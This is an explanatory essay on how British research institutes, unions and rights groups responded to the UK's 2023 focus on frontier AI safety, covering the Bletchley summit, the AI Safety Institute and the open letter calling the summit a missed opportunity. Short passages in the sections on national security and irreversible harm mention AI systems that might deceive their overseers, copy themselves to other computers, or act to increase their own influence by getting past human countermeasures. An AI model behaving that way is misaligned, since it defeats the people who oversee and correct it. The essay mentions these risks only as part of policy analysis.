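# How British research institutes and civil society responded to the UK's turn to frontier AI safety

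## The institutes and Britain's 2023 shift to frontier AI safety

In 2023 the British government put the dangers of the most capable AI systems at the centre of its AI policy. Between April and November, ministers set up a team inside government to test new AI models, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and turned the team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Britain already had researchers and campaigners who studied AI's effects on society, and they had to decide how to respond to the new policy.

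Ministers were concerned about *frontier AI*, their term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released that March. Much of the existing community worked instead on *present harms*, the damage that AI systems already in use do to people. Examples include fraudsters writing phishing emails with chatbots and employers using recruitment software that marks down women.

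Two research institutes are central to this account, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They share some history but have different sources of funding.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) in March 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. It had set up a similar body, a council on the ethics of biology and medicine, in 1991. That month, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, faced accusations of misusing Facebook data, and a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, cited both as cases in which the public examines a technology only after something has gone wrong.

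The Turing helped to found Ada, but only as one of eight contributing partners listed by Nuffield. The others included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Nuffield itself provided the £5 million. Sir Alan Wilson, then the Turing's chief executive, publicly welcomed the new body and later became its executive chair, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. ITPro's *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members* lists Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who directed a programme at the Turing, among the first board members.

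Ada's researchers call their approach *sociotechnical* because they study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. For a tool that reads medical scans, a sociotechnical study would examine how it is used on the ward as well as how accurate it is on test images, to find out whether doctors defer to it, whether it does worse for some patients, and who is accountable for mistakes.

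By the time of the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute was used to calling for legislation. Its work on facial recognition and other biometric systems is a fair example of how it operates. It surveyed public attitudes in 2019, then convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which members of the public deliberated at length, and published the results in 2021. In 2022 it called for new legislation. Its *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to the United Nations, contains the resulting demands, including an independent regulator for biometrics and a moratorium on using the technology to identify people in public places until a law is in force.

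The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) lists independence first among its six working principles and defines it as freedom from government and industry to choose what to study. Ada does take some public money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists Nuffield first, and its additional funders include the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a state body, as well as the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. The Ford Foundation (2024) added $250,000 for the two years to November 2026. But no minister controls the main grant, and this matters most for Ada's independence.

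### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It opened in 2015 to work on data science, and the government added AI to its remit in 2017. In March 2023, shortly before British AI policy changed, it published a new strategy, *Turing 2.0*. The strategy's broad aim was to advance research in both fields and "change the world for the better".

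Turing researchers worked on a very wide range of subjects, including forecasting sea ice, analysing cancer records with the drug company Roche and building a weather model with the Met Office. The policy and ethics programmes are more relevant here. From 2018 a public policy programme worked with civil servants on how government should use AI, and in 2019 it produced the official guidance on AI ethics for the public sector with two government offices. The Turing also ran the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory to track the technical standards that industries write for AI.

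Another part of the institute worked for the government's defence and security bodies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) lists the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and, more recently, MI5 among the institute's strategic partners. In January 2023 the institute opened a defence research centre with money from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The centre later published guides to *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. So the Turing had some experience of testing AI for security before the government set up a team to do it.

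Most of the Alan Turing Institute's core money came from the state through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the public research funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In *The Alan Turing Institute* (2023), a profile from June of that year, UKRI wrote that support from EPSRC and other partners enabled the Turing to give "independent, impartial, and trusted advice". But EPSRC also set terms. In a letter that EPSRC (2024) published among the documents of its 2024 review, the Turing's chief executive, Jean Innes, reported that the institute had rewritten its constitution to meet the council's requirements. EPSRC then awarded it £100 million over five years. The Alan Turing Institute (2025) later reported that it had examined more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Its board wanted this narrowing, and EPSRC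 had made it a condition.

In July 2025 the technology secretary also put pressure on the Turing, writing to its board to propose that it turn towards national security, defence and "sovereign capability", as the minister Vallance (2025) told Parliament in *Alan Turing Institute*. The board promised to do more defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Some staff saw the letter as a threat to the institute's existence. They warned the Charity Commission that the government might withdraw the £100 million, according to a press report, *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns*. In 2026 an independent panel went further. It wanted the institute to have a single mission with resilience, security and defence at its core, and judged its value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help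 shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

Ada was therefore freer than the Turing to criticise government, at least on paper. It is harder to establish whether money changed what the Turing's leaders were willing to say in 2023. The ministerial letter and the 2026 review came later, and they show only that government could use funding to put pressure on the institute. The timing in 2023 is still suggestive. The Turing had no long-term settlement that year, and its leaders later complained of "short-term core funding". Its funder's strategic review also took place in the same year as the summit. The Turing therefore had reasons to avoid a public quarrel with ministers, but its work on security and standards also gave it reasons to welcome the new policy on its merits, and the funding records do not show which mattered more.

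### The wider circle

A looser group of organisations surrounded the two institutes. Trade unions, many of them represented by the Trades Union Congress, became involved in AI through the issues of hiring software and staff surveillance. Digital-rights organisations such as the Open Rights Group became involved through privacy and policing. Some of these groups signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on the eve of the summit. The Royal Society, the national academy for the sciences, and the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences, had more standing in the establishment. University researchers worked through publicly funded programmes such as Responsible AI UK and Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID).

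These organisations are not separate camps, because some of the same people hold roles in several of them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, is a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute and co-directs BRAID, and the University of Edinburgh announced that she was joining the Ada Lovelace Institute's Oversight Board.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

In March 2023, before the turn to frontier AI safety, ministers published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They proposed no new AI law or regulator for the time being. Existing regulators in fields such as medicines, finance and communications would each apply a common set of principles, including safety and fairness. The white paper focused more on uses of AI than on the underlying models.

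In April 2023, the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million, at first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The term covers more than frontier AI. For example, a bank that adapts a small, two-year-old language model to answer its customers is using a foundation model, but not a frontier one. Besides studying safety, the taskforce was meant to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own capabilities.

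Sunak announced the summit in June. That year he also announced that leading AI companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models. By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The others concerned international collaboration, safety measures within companies, joint research on testing, and the use of AI for good.

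The Bletchley summit had few places, so officials arranged 24 events beforehand with partners including the Turing, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a digest of those conversations, warns that no view in it represents a majority. It records broad agreement with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda, as well as concerns about bias, deepfakes, financial crime and lost jobs, which were not on the agenda.

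The government issued a discussion paper on frontier risks on 25 October, and Sunak gave a speech the next day. On 27 October officials published a guide to safety practices, and seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies.

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared intent with no legal force. The junior technology minister Scully (2023) told Parliament a week later that 28 governments had signed it. The signatories set out a first common understanding of frontier AI and its risks, and committed to building a shared scientific basis for judging those risks. They also placed a particularly strong responsibility on the companies that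 develop frontier models.

On the second day, several governments and the companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Developers voluntarily agreed to grant the *pre-deployment access* this required, letting an outside body examine a model before the public could use it. Those present also backed a report on the state of the science, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

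The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing in due course. Someone suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Participants disagreed over which risks should come first, and many wanted current harms tackled as urgently as those at the frontier. Because the summary is the host's own account, it is hard to gauge from it how strong these objections were.

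### A testing body without powers

Sunak launched AISI on the summit's second day. It was the taskforce under a new name and on a permanent footing, with the same chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Only the research on safety moved across, while the taskforce's two other jobs stayed behind in the technology department. Ministers promised to keep up the 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided that the need for it continued. (AISI kept its initials in 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.)

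Its main tool is *model evaluation*, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. An evaluator might, for example, give a model a series of hacking tasks and measure how far it gets and how much it would help an attacker with little skill. Testing a finished product in use is separate. If a hospital builds an assistant on the same model, nobody can tell from the hacking score whether the assistant misleads patients.

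AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament that November, states that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one, whereas a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market. Its evaluations had no pass mark. Parliament passed no Act to create it, and it had no right to demand a model from a company. The government wrote only that it would "seek" the access that companies had already pledged to the taskforce.

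The founders did plan to draw on the existing community. They promised to look at harms to society as well as extreme risks, and for that work they named Ada, the Turing and BRAID among those whose research AISI would build on. They also said AISI would look to work closely with the Turing. In the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Jean Innes of the Turing welcomed AISI and looked forward to collaborating. Heads or senior executives of seven AI and technology companies also appear in the release, but Ada does not, nor does any union or digital-rights group. The omission is not very significant, because a government chooses which supporters to include in its press releases.

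### Opposing, joining, widening

Organisations could respond to the turn to frontier safety in broadly three ways. They could oppose it, arguing that ministers had picked the wrong problem or were listening to the wrong people. They could join the effort by advising the taskforce, lending staff or researching model testing. Or they could accept that the state should examine powerful models and try to widen the work to include systems already in use and the people they affect, perhaps with legal powers to support it.

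Organisations could respond in more than one way. A charity might sit on a government panel while attacking the government's agenda, and a large institute might employ researchers who disagreed with its chief executive. The events before the summit show some of this mixing. The Turing and the academies helped ministers prepare for the summit on frontier AI by hosting these events, and people also used them to talk about discrimination, fraud and jobs.

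## Why the government and extreme-risk researchers chose the frontier

Ministers and the researchers who backed them gave four main reasons for concentrating on frontier AI in 2023. They thought its worst effects would be hard to undo, and that governments knew too little about models that a few companies were building. They also said that other international bodies already dealt with bias and privacy, and that a narrow agenda might bring the United States, China and the companies to the same talks. People who accepted this case did not all fear the same thing.

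### Extinction and national security

Some researchers feared that AI could end human life. Before the summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that people had for the first time set out to build something cleverer than themselves and looked likely to succeed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, summarised Russell's view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* but did not share it. Martin called himself a "securo-pragmatist", meaning someone who sees AI as a set of mostly useful technologies that bring separate, manageable problems. Disinformation and bias had already arrived, while larger cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons might follow. Since each problem needs its own remedy, he doubted that AI safety was a single thing.

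The prime minister drew on both ways of thinking. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with weapons, terrorism and fraud, then turned to the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, which he described as among the most unlikely cases. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but told his listeners not to lose sleep over it.

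The government's Frontier AI Taskforce had a similarly mixed advisory board. Its members included the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

The two groups could support the same testing programme while looking for different things. A security official mainly wants to know how much a model would help a human attacker. Someone who fears extinction also wants to know whether the model might deceive its overseers or copy itself to other computers. AISI's founders listed both as priorities, under separate headings.

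### Harm that nobody could undo

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, sets out the argument about irreversible harm, though officials did not present the paper as government policy. Whether misuse can be stopped depends largely on how a company releases its model. If the company offers the model through an online service, it can watch how people use it and withdraw access. If it publishes the model itself, anyone can copy it and cheaply strip out the safety features, as can anyone who steals a model. Testers who find a dangerous ability after a model has been published or stolen can do little about it.

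The paper describes two ways of losing control. Organisations might hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until the economy depended on these systems and taking back control cost too much. Or an AI system might act to increase its own influence, if it were both disposed to do so and able to get past human countermeasures. Officials wrote that many experts feared a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", and that many others thought it very unlikely.

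The point about release is sound whatever one thinks of superintelligence, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. There was less evidence on how bad the results would be. Officials conceded that it was unclear whether frontier models helped a would-be maker of biological weapons more than a web search did, because studies had not yet compared the two. They also called catastrophic loss of control a hypothetical risk.

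Simpler automated systems can also cause irreversible harm. A family that loses its home after a wrong automated decision about its benefits may never get it back. Frontier AI differs in the possible scale of the loss, which was the hardest part to show in 2023.

If nobody can undo a release, it also seems that someone should be able to stop one, but ministers did not go that far. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on AI and its risks, shared much of the government's concern, but wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that regulators need the power to intervene at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines.

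### What governments did not know

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth counted more than 50 years of such experience across his team. By the end of October, the total was 150 years, according to his *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023). Total years of experience is a crude measure of expertise, but the department clearly started with very little.

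Sunak complained that only the companies that built these models were testing their safety, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". In AISI's founding paper, the government added that company tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run some tests. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent is correct, for instance, a tester has to know what would work, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. Ministers said AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

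Officials also made an economic argument in the discussion paper, comparing unsafe AI with carbon pollution, where a company pays only part of the cost of the damage it causes. A developer that delays a model for more testing falls behind its rivals, while much of the benefit of that testing goes to everyone else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had some evidence that companies were falling short. He and his colleagues checked six large AI companies' policies against the 42 points in the government's October guide to safety practices. All six companies were committed to safety research, but none met every standard, and Meta and Amazon scored lower than the rest. None had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or let outsiders scrutinise its training data. The review was rapid and most of the companies had only just published their policies, so it is better evidence of what they had promised than of what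 they did.

The foreign-affairs institute Chatham House pointed out in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) that only a few countries and laboratories were developing the most powerful systems and that most of the world had no insight into the work. It suggested that AISI might in time lead to something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with independent experts advising governments on the pace of AI and the scale of its risks.

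Of the four arguments, this one had the best evidence in 2023, since Hogarth could point to his own department's staff list. Government knowledge grew afterwards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first public analysis of its test results, drew on two years of testing.

But employing testers helps only if the tests work, and the argument's supporters acknowledged that they might not. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called evaluation a "nascent" field and thought it exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of a system that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. AISI's founders also accepted that their evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model could do.

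Ignorance about AI also extended beyond the frontier. Oliver Marsh made this point in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that tracks the effects of automated decisions. He wrote that people whose welfare payments or credit scores depend on such decisions have very little power to find out what is happening to them. If the government wanted fewer surprises, it could equally have started with these decisions.

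The practical reason for starting with the frontier was that it was small and moving quickly. Users sometimes discovered a model's abilities months after its release, but few companies were building such models, so a small team could hope to keep up with them. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, reassured start-ups by stressing that the summit concerned a small number of companies.

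### The gap in other forums

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave her fullest explanation of why the summit focused on frontier AI in Washington, eleven days after the summit ended. The Brookings Institution's transcript, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), records her saying that she wanted to add to existing international talks without interfering with them. She named the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies had begun that year, as well as the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the United Nations. None of them focused exclusively on the frontier, and she called this the "missing piece of the puzzle".

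The UK government's guide to the summit had already applied the same reasoning to present harms, saying that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to address misinformation, bias and mass automation. Britain had set out its own policy in a white paper in March 2023. Membership was also part of the gap. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government wanted to discuss frontier safety with countries from every region and income group.

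Present harms did get some time at Bletchley, though the guide had assigned them to other bodies. The guide lists two kinds of risk for the summit to focus on, misuse and loss of control. In Washington, Donelan described three, the third being harms to society such as bias, disinformation and threats to elections, and said she had led that discussion herself.

Donelan's claim seems a fair description of what the other forums were doing, but it is less convincing as evidence that anyone had present harms under control. A subject can be on many agendas while nobody acts on it, and the white paper had promised no new law. In reactions to the summit from the University of Oxford (2023), one academic warned against using frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating the well-established harms of current systems. Donelan's argument can justify the subject of a two-day meeting, but it is not enough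 on its own to justify the priorities of a whole policy.

Donelan said on a podcast that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh countered that many well-resourced organisations, often with links to leading technology companies, already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks, and that journalists readily covered the subject.

This does not answer a claim about governments, because even a well-funded non-profit cannot make a ministry understand AI and has no access to state secrets about weapons. Hogarth's account of a department with one frontier researcher suggests that the government did lack expertise, however much work was being done outside it. Marsh himself accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones.

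He argued more convincingly that governments should act as a counterweight to interests that already have money and influence, so the absence of a government forum on a subject is not enough reason to create one. His figures support this only in part. Technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the European Union in a year, he wrote, while one of the main philanthropic funds for civil society work on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. That is a large imbalance between industry and rights groups, but the €113 million covers lobbying on every subject, and much of it may have been unrelated to catastrophic risk.

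The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, ARC Evals and Redwood Research, all concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, and its new staff included people who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft. The government was filling its skills gap with help from the community that Marsh thought already had enough influence. Those skills would have been hard to find elsewhere, and the taskforce also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help design tests of social effects. At events around the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience heard people claim that technology companies had pushed for the narrow focus to control the debate about regulation. The list of partners shows who had access to the taskforce, but it is far from proving that claim.

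### Getting China and the companies into the room

Chatham House reported another reason for supporting the summit, which people could accept whatever they thought of the risks. It was a chance to get the major powers and leading companies to slow down, coordinate and try to control the risks internationally. Sunak defended his invitation to China on similar grounds, arguing that any serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage every leading AI power. Martin agreed, writing that rules could not be called global without Beijing's signature and that excluding China would do nothing to slow its development of AI.

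The plan worked as far as attendance was concerned, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and the European Union. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, credited Britain for including China when it could have copied the G7. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that getting the three powers "in the same room, talking the same language" was a success in itself.

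The narrow agenda probably helped to get China's signature, though it is harder to say whether it was decisive. Martin mentioned China's "horrific misuse of surveillance technology", and a summit on surveillance and discrimination would have put Chinese ministers on the defensive at once. Stopping terrorists from building biological weapons is a much easier aim to share. If the agenda did help, British ministers got the signature partly by leaving out subjects on which many campaigners wanted governments to act.

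China also stayed outside the more practical agreement, a deal on testing models before release between American companies and what Martin called a "western subset" of the governments. AISI's *Fourth progress report* puts the number of countries at 11. Warman thought the deal went much deeper than the declaration and described it as entirely about national security. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did attend closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

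Most countries were not at Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh was heartened that Kenya, the United States and China signed the same text, but he warned against a world in which a club of wealthy countries develops AI and imposes it on everyone else.

The agenda did not last long either. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the host and guests had moved towards speeding up AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, admits that many in the AI safety community had wrongly expected the process begun at Bletchley to remain important.

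### How likely the risks had to be

Someone who doubted that AI would ever threaten humanity could still accept much of this case. The argument about government knowledge depends only on uncertainty, since officials who cannot tell whether a new model would help an attacker have good reason to find out, even if it turns out that it would not. Rival powers can also be brought together without agreeing on a forecast. Donelan's argument requires slightly more, because a gap in the international agenda is worth filling only if it might contain a serious problem.

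The argument about irreversible harm depends more on probability, although ministers tried to limit that dependence. Sunak argued that leaders had to act, however "uncertain and unlikely" the risks were, because the consequences would be so serious. Officials called for more research "regardless of likelihood" in the discussion paper. Donelan said in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* that some risks were already causing harm and others might never materialise, and that the greatest risk was doing nothing.

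This is a reasonable case for spending £100 million to investigate the risks, since even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify that cost. It does not establish how much more to spend or which other work should come second. The claim that the frontier should come before present harms requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the severe risks are and how much government action would reduce them. Sunak offered no figure. People who feared extinction could answer that the stakes were high enough to make up for a low probability, but that reasoning would put almost any possible catastrophe ahead of almost any ordinary harm.

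Martin thought governments had made this mistake before. A decade or two earlier, they had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11". He wrote that they put effort into a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent and gave too little attention to basic software flaws, which criminals and hostile states used every day to steal data and disrupt public services. He accepted that even the most optimistic observer would want some monitoring of existential risk, but he worried about how much limited effort it would take up.

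The comparison is a stronger objection to the fear of extinction than to the security side of the 2023 programme. Criminals were already using AI to write convincing scam messages and imitate voices, so testers who measured a model's hacking ability were studying the next stage of an existing problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh took the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than Martin did, but did not ask ministers to rank it above present harms. On the first day of the summit, he wrote that attention to the frontier must not detract from work on AI systems already affecting vulnerable communities.

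## The groups that opposed the summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 unions have 5.5 million members; Open Rights Group; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI that affect them.

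The signatories complained about both the agenda and the guest list. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about the remote existential risks of frontier AI, and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A government could fix either problem alone, by inviting union leaders to a meeting about rogue superintelligence, for example, or by holding a closed meeting of officials and executives about biased hiring software. The signatories thought the problems were connected, because the companies that built frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules.

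### Harms that were already happening

The TUC published the short letter in full. As examples of present harms, the signatories listed people being fired by algorithm, loan applicants being unfairly profiled by identity or postcode, "authoritarian biometric surveillance" and "discredited predictive policing". They added that a handful of large technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. They gave no cases or figures.

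A ride-hailing company's software can flag a driver's account as fraudulent and close it without a manager reviewing the decision, leaving her without that work. A lender that scores applicants partly by postcode can mark down an ethnic minority concentrated in one area without asking about ethnicity. Live facial recognition compares the faces of everyone who walks past police cameras with a list of wanted people. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Police tend to record more crime where they patrol more, so the forecasts can keep sending them back to the same streets.

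None of these systems needs a frontier model. A lender can score its customers with ordinary statistics, so the government's testing programme could have succeeded completely without helping any of the people the signatories had in mind.

In some cases the state itself was using the technology. Abby Burke, policy manager at Open Rights Group, said in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023) that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale", but gave no numbers. Amnesty International UK pointed out that only a week before the summit, Sunak had promoted AI tools to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. These examples weaken Donelan's defence that other international forums already covered such harms, because British ministers, not the G7 or the OECD, decide how a British department checks benefit claims.

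The signatories also claimed that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not explain how, but the idea is plausible. A regulator that can demand a lender's records, hear complaints and order changes has staff and legal powers that it could later use on more capable systems. The claim is weaker for the risks that most worried security officials. A regulator would not learn how to assess a model's advice on chemical weapons from years of work on biased lending, so the government would still have needed to build up much of the technical testing separately.

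Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar complaint after the summit. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, he granted that the declaration and the new safety institute looked like significant achievements at first glance, but said that, given the existing research, they felt "more like a step in the wrong direction". He argued that researchers had studied AI ethics, regulation and safety intensively over the previous decade and had developed technical and policy solutions. The organisers were in effect ignoring that work, he thought, by focusing on frontier AI and defining safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He agreed that generative AI and foundation models needed more research, but could not see why ministers were so reluctant to take any steps towards "hard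 regulation" of the risks people already faced.

This is a good answer to Sunak's argument that it was too early to write laws for AI, because people have long understood credit scoring. But Mittelstadt was probably too confident about the solutions. He named none in his comment, and measuring bias in a lending model does not settle how much of it the law should allow. Parliament has to decide that, which is another reason to start legislating.

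Mittelstadt's Oxford colleague John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, noticed that governments had stretched the word "safety" in the Bletchley Declaration to cover human rights and the United Nations' development goals. On paper, the declaration was therefore broader than the agenda Mittelstadt had criticised. Tasioulas hoped this meant governments had accepted that framing safety as a matter of existential risk was too narrow, but he also wondered whether that framing had only ever been a way to get attention.

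### Who signed

Unions were the letter's largest signatories by membership. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, they included the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, and the main American and European federations. The British unions that signed included Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists. The membership figures don't show how many members had a view on Bletchley.

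Human-rights and privacy groups signed too, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. So did organisations closer to the technology industry, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), which Tim Berners-Lee founded. Two individual signatories had recently advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an independent committee of experts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation before ministers quietly disbanded the board that September.

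More people signed the letter after it was published. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The UK AI Summit* that the letter had been lost in his email and that he had now added his name. His reason was that "we can't let big tech call all the shots".

The Alan Turing Institute did not sign the letter as an institution, although the British Safety Council's *AI Safety Summit a ‘missed opportunity’ for worker safety* lists it among the signatories. The three organisers, who collected the signatures, claimed only "individuals associated to the AI Council, Alan Turing Institute & British Computing Society", and they had every reason to name the institute if it had signed. The British Safety Council also listed the AI Council as a signatory, even though it described the AI Council as a former committee, which could not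 have signed. It seems to have shortened the organisers' phrase and dropped the word "individuals". Lawrence fits the original phrase well, since he had signed an earlier letter as both a member of the AI Council and a senior AI fellow at the Turing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute probably did not sign the letter either. Neither the organisers nor Computer Weekly named it, although it would have been one of the best-known British research bodies on the list. They named only some of the more than 100 signatories, so this is not conclusive. Ada's place at the summit would not explain why it did not sign, because Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, also had places and did sign.

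### Who had a seat at Bletchley

On 31 October, the day after the letter, the UK government updated its list of confirmed attendees. The list had 46 entries for academia and civil society and 40 for companies and other bodies connected with the industry. By this count of organisations, large technology companies did not dominate the summit, but the list does not show who spoke or whose views ministers took seriously.

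At least 17 of those 46 places went to universities or parts of universities. Others went to groups concerned with extreme risks, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Ada had a place, as did the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. No trade union was on the list, though Sony and Palantir, an American data company, were. None of the letter's three organisers was on it, and neither were Liberty, Privacy International or Big Brother Watch.

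Unions had relevant experience for the discussion on harms to society that Donelan herself led at Bletchley. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, noted that AI was already affecting "how we work, how we're hired and who gets fired". An official could defend the guest selection on the grounds that places were limited, the summit was about the most capable models, and a union has no special knowledge of biological weapons. But the government could have given up one or two of its 40 industry places without losing any expertise on frontier models.

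Ministers could also cite the 24 events they arranged before the summit. According to the UK government, ministers attended most of them, and hundreds of people and organisations took part, including charities and community groups. Officials also held roundtables for think tanks, investors and chief executives, and took questions online. They called this a "truly inclusive public dialogue".

The record shows that officials listened to people outside the companies, but this doesn't resolve the main complaint. The government had published the summit's five objectives before it began this round of engagement, so participants were commenting on an agenda that ministers had already set. Its partners also included the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network for technology entrepreneurs, but no group that represents workers or people harmed by automated decisions. Some participants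 raised those subjects, but none had any power over the programme.

The signatories described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", which is consistent with everything in the government's record. They also accurately called the summit a "closed door event", since nobody could attend without an invitation. Some attendees, including Ada, agreed with them, writing in CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023) that only a small subset of their field had been invited.

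### The other meetings that week

Critics and other groups outside the summit also held their own events. The People's Summit for AI Safety took place in London on the day the letter came out. A coalition led by The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, arranged it as an "antidote" to the government's summit, according to the group's *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders*.

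The organisers named four areas of risk they thought Bletchley was neglecting: privacy and online safety, jobs and monopoly power, democracy, and rights and equality. They wanted governments to break up monopolies in AI, regulate for privacy and safety, and oversee systems aggressively to prevent discrimination. They also wanted technology platforms to take emergency measures against election disinformation before the 2024 votes. Carsten Jung, an economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, called for a strong supervisory hub for AI. He said self-regulation had failed in finance and social media and would fail again.

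Cori Crider, director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, made the argument about monopoly in more detail. A coroner had found that Instagram posts contributed to the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and Meta, which owns Instagram, had promised to change. Yet in the week before the summit, more than 40 American states announced that they were suing Meta for endangering young people. Crider argued that Instagram's users have few other places to go, so Meta can ignore fines. She wanted Sunak to protect a digital markets bill, already before Parliament, from lobbyists who were trying to weaken it. This was a specific request that he could have acted on at once. It also shows how broadly the People's Summit defined AI safety, since a competition law for social media has very little to do with testing new models.

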